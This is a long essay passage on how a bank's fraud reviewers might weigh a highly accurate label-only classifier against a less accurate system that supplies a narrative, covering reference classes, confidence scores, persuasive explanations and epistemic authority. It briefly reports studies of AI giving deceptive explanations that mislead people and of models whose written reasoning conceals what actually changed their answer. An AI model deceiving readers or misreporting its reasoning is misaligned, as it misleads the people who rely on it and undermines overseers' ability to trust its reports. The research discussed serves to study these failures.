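The disputed payment has many features, and it isn't obvious which of them should define the class of similar cases. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) traces this difficulty, known as the *reference class problem*, to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the example of estimating the risk that a man called Sam will die within 12 months. Mortality data is plentiful, but the estimate depends on which of Sam's characteristics we use, and no one else shares all of them.

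A narrower class matches the disputed payment more closely but contains fewer past cases, and a class that matches it in every detail contains none. Suppose the bank has tested the classifier on 200 payments in the new format and it was right on 120. A 95% confidence interval for its reliability on those payments is about 53% to 67%, so its chance of being right in the dispute is between 22% and 33%. Now suppose only 10 of those payments were also large and sent to new payees, and the classifier was right on 6. The interval widens to 31% to 83%, and the classifier's chance of being right in the dispute is between 10% and 55%.

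Statisticians often combine the narrow class's rate with a broader class's rate. Say the classifier had been right on 9 of the 10 payments. The team could treat the broader 60% rate as another 20 payments, 12 of them classified correctly. Its estimate would then be 21/30 = 70%, not 90%. The choice of 20 is a judgment about how similar the two classes are, and it matters less as the narrow class grows.

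*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that we can't measure the probability of an individual event, only the average over a sufficiently large class. That average can still show that a claimed probability is wrong. If the classifier gets only 60% of 200 new-format payments right, the 99% figure doesn't hold for that format.

Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), Alan Hájek argues that basically every interpretation of probability has some version of it. Even if one class is the right one, we may be unable to find out which. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it isn't really a problem, because different prediction methods can be calibrated on different sets of cases and we can choose a method that is calibrated on the sets we care about. This helps a bank,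 which can ask for separate accuracy figures by format, amount and type of payee. But the bank still needs enough past cases of each kind, and it has to think of the relevant distinction.

### Rare but serious errors

A good success rate may not be enough even if it applies to the case at hand. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of computational science, argued that one egregious error can be a reason to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if the error is too rare to affect its success rate. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket. Its engineers reused software modules that had worked well on Ariane 4, without adequately checking that they suited the new rocket's flight path. Soon after launch, a velocity figure was too large for the space the software allotted to it, and the rocket veered off course, began to break up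 and destroyed itself.

Durán defends *computational reliabilism*, the view that we are justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable process produced it. The signs of a reliable process include technical performance, sound scientific methods and scrutiny by the relevant communities. His reply to Humphreys depends on the source of the error:

- A random glitch may just be bad luck, which is no reason to stop trusting the algorithm. If independent runs under similar conditions repeat the error, it is probably systematic.
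- If conditions have changed, as when people started wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system.
- If the evidence for reliability rested on a flawed measure and a better one becomes available, users should adopt the better one and revise their assessment.
- If everyone overlooked a relevant factor, debate and cross-checking may uncover it. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.

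The severity of an error matters to the review team mainly when they decide what to do. A rare, disastrous error on another payment doesn't by itself make the classifier less likely to be right about this one. But the kind of error can point to a wider fault. If the classifier once flagged a hospital's regular monthly payroll, it may be using irrelevant features, which could cause other errors too.

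Most of Durán's advice is about how to treat an algorithm after finding an error, but the team doesn't yet know whether there is one. Rerunning the classifier won't tell them, since a wrong country code would probably produce the same label every time. The advice about changed conditions is more useful because the team can follow it before knowing which system is right. *Of opaque oracles* similarly argues that in science, the justification for relying on an opaque AI system is empirical evidence that it is reliable in the given context.

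### Confidence scores

The bank's classifier outputs only a label, but most classifiers compute a score for each possible answer, and the bank may be able to retrieve those scores. If low scores reliably accompanied errors, the team could use them to estimate how reliable the classifier is on cases like this one, without choosing a reference class by hand.

AUROC is the usual measure of how well scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 "decision models", which pick one of several options and return a probability for each. On 1,273 medical exam questions, their AUROCs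 ranged from 0.77 to 0.90.

One of these models, JEV, was right on 88.3% of the questions. It gave 877 of its answers a probability of at least 90%, and 15 of those (1.7%) were wrong. Of its other 396 answers, 134 (34%) were wrong. Suppose the bank's classifier had these two error rates on a yes/no question and disagreed with an independent system that is right 80% of the time. The classifier would be 93% likely to be right if its confidence was high and 33% likely if it was low. So its confidence score can matter as much as knowing the payment format.

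But the same score can correspond to different accuracy in different models. For answers to which they assigned a probability of at least 90%, JEV and another model, Solar Decide, both averaged about 98%. JEV was right on 98% of these answers and Solar Decide on 89%. The worst of the 13 models was right on 87.2%.

The confidence scores of very accurate systems are also hard to test, because these systems make so few errors. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Luna made only four errors in each of two languages. A 90% confidence threshold would have sent 82 answers for review, including seven of the eight errors. That is encouraging, but eight errors are too few to show how well the scores work. A bank with 100 known errors among 10,000 payments could test its system's scores better, though perhaps not for each type of payment separately.

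How well a language model's stated confidence predicts whether it is right depends heavily on the task. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 for two models on 99 trivia questions. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to match written answers to authors of different ages, and their confidence was almost useless. Three were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 nearly always gave a figure close to 88 out of 100. A team therefore shouldn't trust a confidence score on a kind of case where nobody has tested it.

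### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Software can also flag inputs that differ from the training data. Such novelty detectors usually examine either the classifier's confidence or its internal representation of the input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither can be dependable. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate them. If an airplane shares some of those features with one of the animals, the classifier may confidently label it as that animal.

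They tested 14 image models with the detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, detectors that used the classifier's confidence missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did worse, missing over 90% of the examples from two other datasets. Larger models and more data helped, but slowly. Adding an "anything else" category to the classifier worked only when the unfamiliar examples used in training resembled later ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that, even in theory, no detector can be perfect if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

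A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input, and many errors occur on familiar ones. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 19 existing methods for predicting an image classifier's errors on altered or unusual images. For three main models, the classifier's confidence alone had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. Several novelty detectors did no better than chance on one of the models, and none beat confidence alone on any of the three. Shin and Kim's own method, which combines confidence with a measure of how typical the image is of its predicted class, raised AUROC by less than 0.01. It also can't catch an error when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

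Plain confidence was also hard to beat in other comparisons. *ShiftGuard* (2026) found that confidence matched or outperformed distance from the training data on familiar images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a benchmark of medical images from changed conditions in which no single score was best throughout. But Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found that classifiers were substantially more reliable with two scores than with one when they had to handle both unfamiliar inputs and ordinary errors.

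Suppose the bank had a novelty detector that flagged 5% of old-format payments and 40% of new-format ones, roughly in line with the image results. A flag would raise the probability that a payment is in the new format from 2% to 14%. In a disagreement over a flagged payment, the classifier would be 80% likely to be right, compared with 97% for an unflagged one. The team can do much better by reading the format from the payment record and checking whether the classifier's training and test data included it. If the payment is in the new format, that chance falls to 27%.

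## How much the narrative should count

So far the team has used the reason-giving system's answer but ignored its narrative about the house deposit. A narrative can help in three ways. How convincing it is may indicate whether the answer is right, it may contain facts the team didn't have, and it may include steps that someone can check, such as a call to the notary. A narrative can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a clumsy one-line note with the notary's name gives the team something to check, which a fluent account without names or dates does not.

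### The likelihood ratio of a convincing narrative

A convincing narrative is evidence for an answer only if right answers come with convincing narratives more often than wrong answers do. Its likelihood ratio is the share of right answers with a narrative that convincing, divided by the share of wrong answers with one.

Suppose the bank's reviewers find the narrative convincing for 90% of the system's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing narrative then divides the odds in the classifier's favour by 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, lowering them from 24.75:1 to 22:1, and the classifier is still 95.7% likely to be right. If reviewers found only 30% of the narratives for wrong answers convincing, the ratio would be 3, the odds would fall to 8.25:1, and the classifier would be 89% likely to be right.

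Here are the same figures as counts, for the 2,060 disagreements expected in 10,000 payments. The figures are based on the assumption that narratives are equally convincing whether the systems agree or disagree.

| Disagreements | Reason-giving system right | Reason-giving system wrong | Classifier's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 1,980 | 96.1% |
| Narrative convincing (90% against 80%) | 72 | 1,584 | 95.7% |
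| Narrative convincing (90% against 30%) | 72 | 594 | 89.2% |
| Narrative unconvincing (90% against 30%) | 8 | 1,386 | 99.4% |

How much a narrative should count depends on how often wrong answers come with one just as good, which is easy to overlook when the narrative fits its answer well. If 90% of right answers have convincing narratives, the classifier would still be more likely to be right unless fewer than 3.6% of wrong answers had them too.

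The narrative matters more if the team already doubts the classifier. In the earlier example, a 25% suspicion that the payment was in an unfamiliar format left the classifier 69% likely to be right. A narrative with a ratio of 3 would lower that to 42%, assuming the ratio is the same in both formats.

The bank can measure the ratio by taking old disputed payments whose true status it now knows, hiding the outcomes from reviewers, and asking them which narratives they find convincing. Without such a test, the team has only its impression of this narrative and doesn't know how often wrong answers make the same impression.

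### Counting the narrative twice

The system gave explanations throughout the test that showed it to be right 80% of the time. If most of them were about as good as this one, the 80% already reflects explanations of this quality, and a good explanation is no reason for the team to think the system is more than 80% likely to be right.

If the system is right 80% of the time and gives convincing narratives for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, 88% of all its narratives are convincing. Its answers are right 81.8% of the time when the narrative is convincing and 66.7% of the time when it isn't. A convincing narrative therefore raises the probability that its answer is right by less than two percentage points. If every narrative were convincing, a convincing narrative wouldn't raise that probability at all.

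If a team gave the narrative as much weight as another independent system that is right 80% of the time, it would divide the odds that the classifier is right by 4 again. It would then put the probability that the classifier is right at 86%, when the correct figure is 95.7%.

Facts in the narrative can also lead to double counting. Suppose the system answered "legitimate" because it had read about the house sale, and the team judges that what it read is 12 times as likely if the payment is honest. The team should then use 12 in place of the system's usual factor of 4. With even prior odds, that gives 99/12 = 8.25 to 1 for fraud, or 89%. Multiplying 12 by 4 would use the house sale twice and put the probability of fraud at only 67%. (Whether the classifier also knew about the sale is a further question.)

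The factor of 12 also has to reflect the evidence the team has, which is only an unconfirmed account of a house sale. A confirmed sale would be strong evidence, but a thief who expects questions may prepare a cover story, and a language model may invent details. Naming a notary makes the story more convincing, but it also adds a detail that could be false. The name is useful mainly because the team can look the notary up.

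### Whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones

Several experiments have measured how often people accept right and wrong AI answers, with and without explanations. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested 125 high-school graduates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). Each judged AI answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems, of which four answers were right and four were wrong. The researchers chose problems that the participants would be unlikely to solve themselves, and paid a bonus for each correct judgment. Dividing the two acceptance rates gives the likelihood ratio of a reader's approval:

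| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio | Classifier's chance of being right after such an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 95.7% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 95.1% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 95.0% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 94.7% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 94.5% |

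The last column shows what would happen in the bank's case if its reviewers were no better than these participants. Each explanation would move the classifier's probability by less than two percentage points.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, though their figures are somewhat more favorable. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. With only 25 people in each group, however, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Giving arguments both for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by about 7 points, and still raised acceptance of right ones. The bank could copy this by asking its system for the best case against its own answer.

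Asking for both sides also helps the team spot a system that can write an equally convincing narrative for any conclusion. If its case for fraud is as convincing as its case that the payment is legitimate, the team can learn very little from how well either is written.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that an AI's answer was right after reading its explanation. The estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 or 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 of guessing. The models' internal confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

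These were older models, but the study also suggests how to improve a narrative. People's confidence fell sharply when an explanation began with words like "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A narrative that expresses doubt when the answer is more likely to be wrong can therefore be better evidence than one that always sounds certain.

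*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that the type of explanation accompanying an AI's prediction had no significant effect on people's accuracy. The 320 participants predicted whether people earned above a certain income or whether students would pass a course. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw a narrative that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral narratives than with none, but an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came in cases where the AI was wrong.

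Some people barely read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* describes a study in which one explanation contained a hidden instruction, and 87% of the participants who were shown it missed it. They had little reason to read on, though, because the AI had agreed with their first choice on that question. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised participants' accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, but about a quarter of them saw no explanations, so this doesn't show that the explanations helped.

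### Persuasive narratives for wrong answers

A convincing narrative could even have a ratio below 1, if wrong answers came with more convincing narratives than right answers did. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after hearing from an AI. An incorrect label without an explanation raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points, and a misleading explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the incorrect label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a misleading explanation lowered it by a further 0.72.

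Misleading explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison wasn't part of the registered plan, and the difference may arise because people who already lean towards the truth can move further when an AI misleads them than when it agrees with them. The researchers had also selected the explanations for quality, so they were better than a model's average attempt. Readers had some protection, since explanations whose premises didn't support the conclusion were less effective at making false headlines believable.

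The bank should expect some selection of this kind too. Thieves who find that claiming a payment is for a house deposit gets it released will use that story again. A system that repeats the story will produce convincing narratives for fraudulent payments, where they do the most harm.

Conversation alone doesn't show people which AI to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which an adviser discussed reasoning questions with participants or, in some conditions, just stated an answer. The researchers chose which answer the AI had to defend. When participants learned the correct answer after each round, AI advisers that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for those that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which Jones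 and colleagues interpret as no advantage for either.

Arguing for the truth gave an adviser little advantage, and it helped only when participants had already been very confident in their answer. So people can learn which adviser to trust, but they learn it much more from results than from arguments. The bank already has results for both of its systems, the 99% and the 80%.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that step-by-step reasoning makes a system look like something that thinks. In their account, people defer to the system when they also believe that it knows more than they do. The appearance of thinking isn't enough on its own, since people know that other humans think but wouldn't let most of them calculate a drug dose. In one study the paper discusses, some clinicians who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical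 facts concluded that the model must know something they didn't.

Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no new experiment, so they can't show how large the effect is. They also mention evidence that experienced physicians resist incorrect AI advice better than lay people do. A trained fraud team may also do better than the online participants in most of these studies, which is another reason for the bank to test its own reviewers.

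### Asking another AI to judge

The team could give the narrative to a third AI system and ask whether the answer is right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can read images. Each model judged answers to questions about medical images, charts and photographs, and the researchers varied only the explanation given with each answer. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that had no explanation, 29.7% of those with a plain justification and 28.6% of those with step-by-step reasoning. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain justifications.

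The models also rejected fewer right answers, down from 23.3% to about 12%. Cai and colleagues found no clear change in how well the models told right from wrong on average; the models had mostly become more willing to accept answers. Their acceptances became less informative, because with an explanation they were only about 1.24 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, down from 1.33. Their rejections became more informative, because they were about 2.4 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, up from 1.8.

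If those ratios held for payments, the bank's classifier would be 95.2% likely to be right if an AI judge approved the house-deposit narrative, and about 98% likely if the judge rejected it despite its plausibility. But the models varied widely around the averages. Two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

AI judges did much better in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), which planted an error in a lawyer's submission and gave eight models the correct record of the case. The models adopted the error in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). This doesn't prove that they checked the record, because they may have remembered some of the cases. They corrected the error in only 9% of rulings under the basic instructions, and in 25% when the prompt stated that doing so was their duty. A team that uses an AI judge should therefore give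 it the payment records and explicitly ask it to list what is wrong with the narrative.

### Explanations that someone can check

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2022) account for these mixed results by arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. In their example, a person uses an AI to find out whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the AI answers only "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws a path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. The person can then be more accurate than either they or the AI would be alone, even if the AI is less accurate than they are.

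That last point matters to the bank, because the reason-giving system could be useful even though it is wrong twenty times as often as the classifier. But the argument also explains why so many explanations fail. Most explanations in the studies Fok and Weld review show which features influenced the AI, such as by highlighting words in a product review. Seeing that the AI noticed the word "terrible" doesn't tell a reader whether the review is negative overall. In one of the studies, on fraud detection, the explanations didn't improve decisions either.

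Sometimes verification can confirm a claim but can't refute it. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but an invalid one doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, a notary's confirmation of the sale would be strong evidence that the payment is legitimate, but an unanswered call to the notary wouldn't prove fraud. Some questions allow hardly any verification, such as whether a customer will repay a loan in five years.

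The effort needed to check a narrative also matters. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) draws on earlier work to say that explanations help when users can verify the answer, and that users verify it only when this takes little enough effort. A narrative that gives the notary's name and registration number is therefore more useful for checking than a longer one that describes the house.

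Newer results broadly fit the argument. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations for a fact-checking system quoted the relevant evidence and described how it supported the verdict. Unlike the summaries in some earlier studies, these explanations didn't make people rely on wrong advice more than they did without an explanation. The researchers warn that a system could still quote selectively, but a reader who has the passage can at least check the surrounding text.

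*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study in which AI-assisted radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted suspicious areas. They were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Radiologists can examine a highlighted area themselves, so the highlight is useful even though it doesn't prove that a lesion is there.

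So the notary's name may be worth far more as evidence than the narrative's persuasiveness, but most of that value depends on someone calling to check it. Until then, the name counts as evidence only if false narratives are less likely than true ones to contain names that would stand up to a check. Language models can easily invent names, and the bank would have to check its old cases to learn how often its own system does.

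### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A narrative can misdescribe how the system reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately describes the process that produced the output. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a model's written reasoning is faithful only if each step makes a difference to the answer. One test is to replace a statement in the reasoning with its opposite. If the model still gives the same answer, the statement was irrelevant.

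Models often fail such tests. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure. Researchers add a misleading hint to the question, and the model changes its answer to match, but its written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. Such failures also happen outside artificial set-ups. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which some leading models answered "yes" both when asked whether one quantity was greater than another and when asked the reverse, and gave reasoning to support each answer.

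*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises findings that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, as in a long calculation. At other times, models settle on an answer early and go on producing steps that no longer affect it. A house-deposit narrative is short and simple, so the system could easily have reached its answer some other way.

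Human reasons have the same weakness. *Judge AI* (2026) discusses an experiment with 31 judges in which sympathy for a defendant seemed to influence their decisions, though none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. The sample was small, but it would be odd to demand perfect faithfulness from the bank's system and not from the people who review its work.

An unfaithful narrative may still be useful. Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether people can verify the answer. This seems right for the notary, whose confirmation would be just as useful however the system got to "legitimate".

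But faithfulness does matter when a narrative is used to judge how good the answer is. If the system settles on an answer and then writes the best narrative it can for it, the narrative may be equally good whether the answer is right or wrong, in which case its ratio will be close to 1. If the narrative reflects the work that led to the answer, mistakes in that work are more likely to show.

It also affects what the team should conclude if part of the narrative turns out to be false. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who says he is turning down a proposal because there is no money for it, when his real worry is how the change would affect his own job. Lack of money may be a good reason to refuse, but finding the money wouldn't change his mind. Similarly, if the reason-giving system really based its answer on the customer's long and spotless record, and the narrative left that out,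 a false detail about the house would count against the narrative, but the answer could still be right.

### A story about this case against a statistic

Some people would still object that the 99% is only a statistic, while the narrative is about this customer and this payment. In *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI*, Butts (2020) supports this intuition with a well-known case from legal philosophy, which he applies to systems like the classifier. In a yard of 100 prisoners, 99 riot and attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one stayed out of it. Many philosophers think it is unacceptable to convict any given prisoner because he is 99% likely to be guilty, though Butts notes that David Papineau has recently defended convicting on such strong statistical evidence.

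Butts suggests that the difference lies in direct evidence. He writes that if you see Robert punch Willem, there is a 100% chance that Robert did it, whereas someone who sees only Willem's sore face and Robert's sore knuckles has to infer what happened. This can't be the whole explanation, because eyewitnesses make mistakes. A court might well convict on the word of a witness who is right 95% of the time but refuse to convict on the 99% statistic, so the witness must add something other than a higher probability.

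The philosopher Martin Smith thinks that justified belief requires what he calls *normic support*, and that a high probability isn't enough. Evidence gives normic support to a conclusion if, given that evidence, it would take more explaining for the conclusion to be false than for it to be true. Suppose all but one of the hundred prisoners in a yard attacked a guard. If a witness reports seeing a particular prisoner attack the guard and he is innocent, there has to be some explanation, such as that she lied or confused him with someone else. If a prisoner picked at random from the yard turns out to be innocent, there is nothing special to explain, since one of the hundred had to be.

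This probably doesn't favour the narrative. The classifier's label depends on the details of this payment and would probably have been different for a routine grocery bill, whereas the figure of 99 in 100 is the same for every prisoner, whatever he did. If the label is wrong, there may well be an explanation, such as an unfamiliar format or a wrong country code, even if nobody ever finds it. The narrative also isn't much like an eyewitness report, because the system didn't watch the customer sign a contract. If the narrative is false, the explanation may simply be that language models sometimes produce false narratives, which isn't abnormal for a system that is wrong one time in five.

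Even if the narrative had more normic support, it wouldn't follow that the payment is more likely to be legitimate. Suppose nobody will be punished for the riot, and the guard just wants to guess whether a particular prisoner took part. She should guess that he did, despite the reluctance to convict, because if she guessed this way about all the prisoners she would be right 99 times out of 100.

That suggests the intuition is partly about blame. A prisoner convicted on the yard statistic would have been convicted whatever he did, so the threat of punishment would give him no reason to stay out of the riot. This is a good objection to convicting him, but it isn't evidence about whether he took part. A court that insists on individual evidence may also make more errors. Convicting all 100 prisoners would punish one innocent person, while 100 convictions based on witnesses who are right 80%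 of the time would punish 20.

Blame doesn't fully explain this reluctance, because people also hesitate to say outright, before a lottery draw, that a ticket will lose, when nobody is accused of anything. Smith may therefore be right that a high probability doesn't always justify outright belief. But the review team doesn't have to settle that question, because it only needs to know how likely fraud is to decide whether to hold a payment. It can be 96% confident of fraud without asserting that the payment is fraudulent.

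Butts gives another example that looks similar but raises a different problem. An AI for diagnosing tuberculosis had used the type of X-ray machine as a clue, and he argues that no reasonable doctor would base a diagnosis on that. One good reason to worry is that the AI could be less reliable in another hospital, where the link between machine and disease might not exist. If the link did hold for the patient at hand, the type of machine would be evidence, even if it made an unsatisfying explanation.

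The prison-yard case does matter if the bank wants to do more than hold the money. Closing the customer's account for fraud or reporting her to the police would amount to an accusation. She could fairly ask for evidence about what she did, and a label without reasons gives her nothing to answer, even if the system that produced it is right 99% of the time.

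## Whether the classifier has already taken the reasons into account

The disputed payment is about the size of a typical house deposit, which fits the narrative. But the amount was one of the classifier's inputs, and the classifier still labelled the payment "fraud". If the classifier gives the amount the right weight, a reviewer who then treats it as a reason to believe the customer is counting it twice.

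This is easier to see with a classifier that outputs a probability. Suppose 90% of the payments it scores at 90% are fraudulent, and the same holds for deposit-sized payments. A reviewer who sees a score of 90% and then notices that the payment is deposit-sized should stay at 90%. The amount may have lowered the score from 95%, but the 90% already includes that. If instead only 80% of deposit-sized payments with this score are fraudulent, the classifier gives the amount too little weight, and the reviewer should go down to 80%. That divides the odds of fraud by 2.25 (from 9:1 to 4:1), even if the amount alone would justify dividing them by much more.

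How much weight a reason deserves therefore depends on what it adds for someone who already knows the classifier's output, and even a very good reason can add nothing if the classifier has already taken it into account.

### The preemption view

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in relation to human experts. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends the preemption view, on which an authority's judgment replaces one's own reasons. She allows that even inanimate objects such as GPS systems can be authoritative, so a classifier could be too, though she thinks that authority between people involves something more.

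Her track-record argument adapts an example from Joseph Raz, which Keren explains in detail in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. In the example, you have to decide whether to sell some shares, and all you know about a financial expert is that she gets such decisions right more often than you do. If you always follow her, your error rate falls to hers, but if you sometimes follow your own judgment instead, it ends up between hers and what it would be if you always decided for yourself.

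Based on the bank's figures, a team that always followed the classifier would make 100 errors over 10,000 payments, while a team that sided with the reason-giving system in a random half of the 2,060 disagreements would make 1,050.

But this is only an argument against giving one's own reasons too much weight. A team that weighed both systems' answers correctly would put the odds at 24.75 to 1 in the classifier's favor in every disagreement, so it would always side with the classifier and make the same 100 errors. A team that overruled the classifier only when it had good evidence of a mistake could make fewer errors.

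Keren accepts preemption but objects to the argument for a different reason. Someone with shares must either sell or keep them, whereas someone forming a belief can also suspend judgment. An expert is more likely to be wrong when you disagree with her than when you agree, so you can have a lower rate of false beliefs than she does by suspending judgment in some disagreements. If the team believed the classifier only when the other system agreed, its rate of false beliefs would fall from 1% to 0.25%, but it would give up 1,980 true beliefs to avoid 80 false ones.

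Zagzebski replies that the authority can also suspend judgment, and that you should then do the same. The bank's classifier can't suspend judgment, because it outputs a label for every payment. Zagzebski adds that the right policy depends on how much you value truth and how much you hate falsehood. For the bank's two systems, suspending judgment in every disagreement is worthwhile only if a false belief is more than 24.75 times as bad as a true one is good.

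A source's being more reliable than someone else isn't enough to justify believing it. In Keren's example, Al is very likely to be wrong about some question, and Sue is only slightly less likely to be. Al isn't justified in believing what Sue tells him, and Zagzebski agrees that her principle needs qualification here. Similarly, a classifier that is right 60% of the time on a new payment format may be the best source the bank has for those payments, but the team shouldn't simply believe its labels.

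### Preemption as a kind of defeat

In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann base preemption on undercutting defeat instead of track records. When a layperson learns what an authority believes, she gains a reason to believe it too, and a reason to think that the authority has evaluated her evidence better than she can. Her own evaluation is then a poor guide, so she should stop relying on it. They call this *source-sensitive defeat* because it discredits one source of her belief, her own reading of the evidence, but not necessarily the others.

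Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, turns this into an argument with two premises:

1. If a layperson weighs evidence that the expert has already considered, in addition to the expert's judgment, her conclusion will differ from the expert's.
2. If it differs under these conditions, it is most likely irrational.

Weighing that evidence will therefore most likely make her conclusion irrational. The first premise is most plausible for degrees of confidence, since any extra weight should change them at least slightly. Grundmann supports the second premise by noting that the layperson might have counted something twice, relied on evidence that the expert would recognise as false or irrelevant, or weighed the evidence badly.

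The argument applies only if the layperson has no reason to believe any of the following:

- She has relevant evidence that the expert lacks.
- The expert's judgment rests on reasons from outside the expert's field.
- The same evidence permits several equally rational answers.

Jennifer Lackey, a critic of preemption, rejects the first premise. She argues that a layperson could give her own evidence some weight and still reach exactly the expert's view by giving the expert's judgment enough weight. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that it is hard to see how evidence with any weight could leave the layperson's confidence unchanged.

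A reviewer can consider the amount carefully and correctly conclude that it makes no difference, because the classifier's 90% score already reflects it. She has then used all her evidence and still agrees with the classifier. So the first premise is true of someone who adds up reasons as if they were independent, but it needn't be true of someone who asks what each reason adds to the others.

The argument is also harder to apply to the bank's classifier because its label could come from a score of 51% or 99.9%, so the team has no degree of confidence to copy. The team has to use the classifier's local reliability instead, which may depend on the amount. Even if the classifier weighed the amount perfectly, the team can legitimately use it to decide how far to trust the label. This is different from treating the amount as another sign that the customer is honest.

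### The total evidence view

Lackey defends the total evidence view, on which an expert's judgment is strong evidence that one should combine with everything else one knows. Jäger (2022) agrees in *Epistemic Authority*, though he accepts that preemption may be appropriate for someone who is completely clueless about the question and knows the authority to be highly reliable.

His simplest argument is that authorities aren't omniscient. He retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who had to plan a long flight as a trainee pilot. After careful calculations, he chose a route and an altitude of 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly another way at 5,500 feet, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered the reasons for Bocheński's plan.

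Grundmann can agree that the trainee's reasons would count if the trainee had grounds to think the instructor had missed them. He and Jäger differ over what to assume when there is no sign either way. Grundmann thinks an expert has most probably considered whatever a layperson has, so the layperson should set her own reasons aside. Jäger asks what justifies that assumption. The answer may depend on the expert. It is reasonable to assume that an experienced pilot has thought about altitude, but much less reasonable to assume that a classifier has used a fact nobody gave it.

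A layperson may also have a method as good as the expert's. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks on a clear night and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann reply that the astronomer has no special authority on what anyone can see by looking. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would then also lose her authority if the layperson did see the comet. But she could lose it on that question and still be the best person to ask about next year's comets. Similarly, a phone call can be better than the classifier for finding out whether a house sale exists, even though the classifier is better at detecting fraud in general.

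Jäger also reports an argument by Katherine Dormandy about cases of agreement. If you have a reason *r* to believe something and then learn that an authority believes it too (*a*), she argues, the two together support it better than the authority's belief alone:

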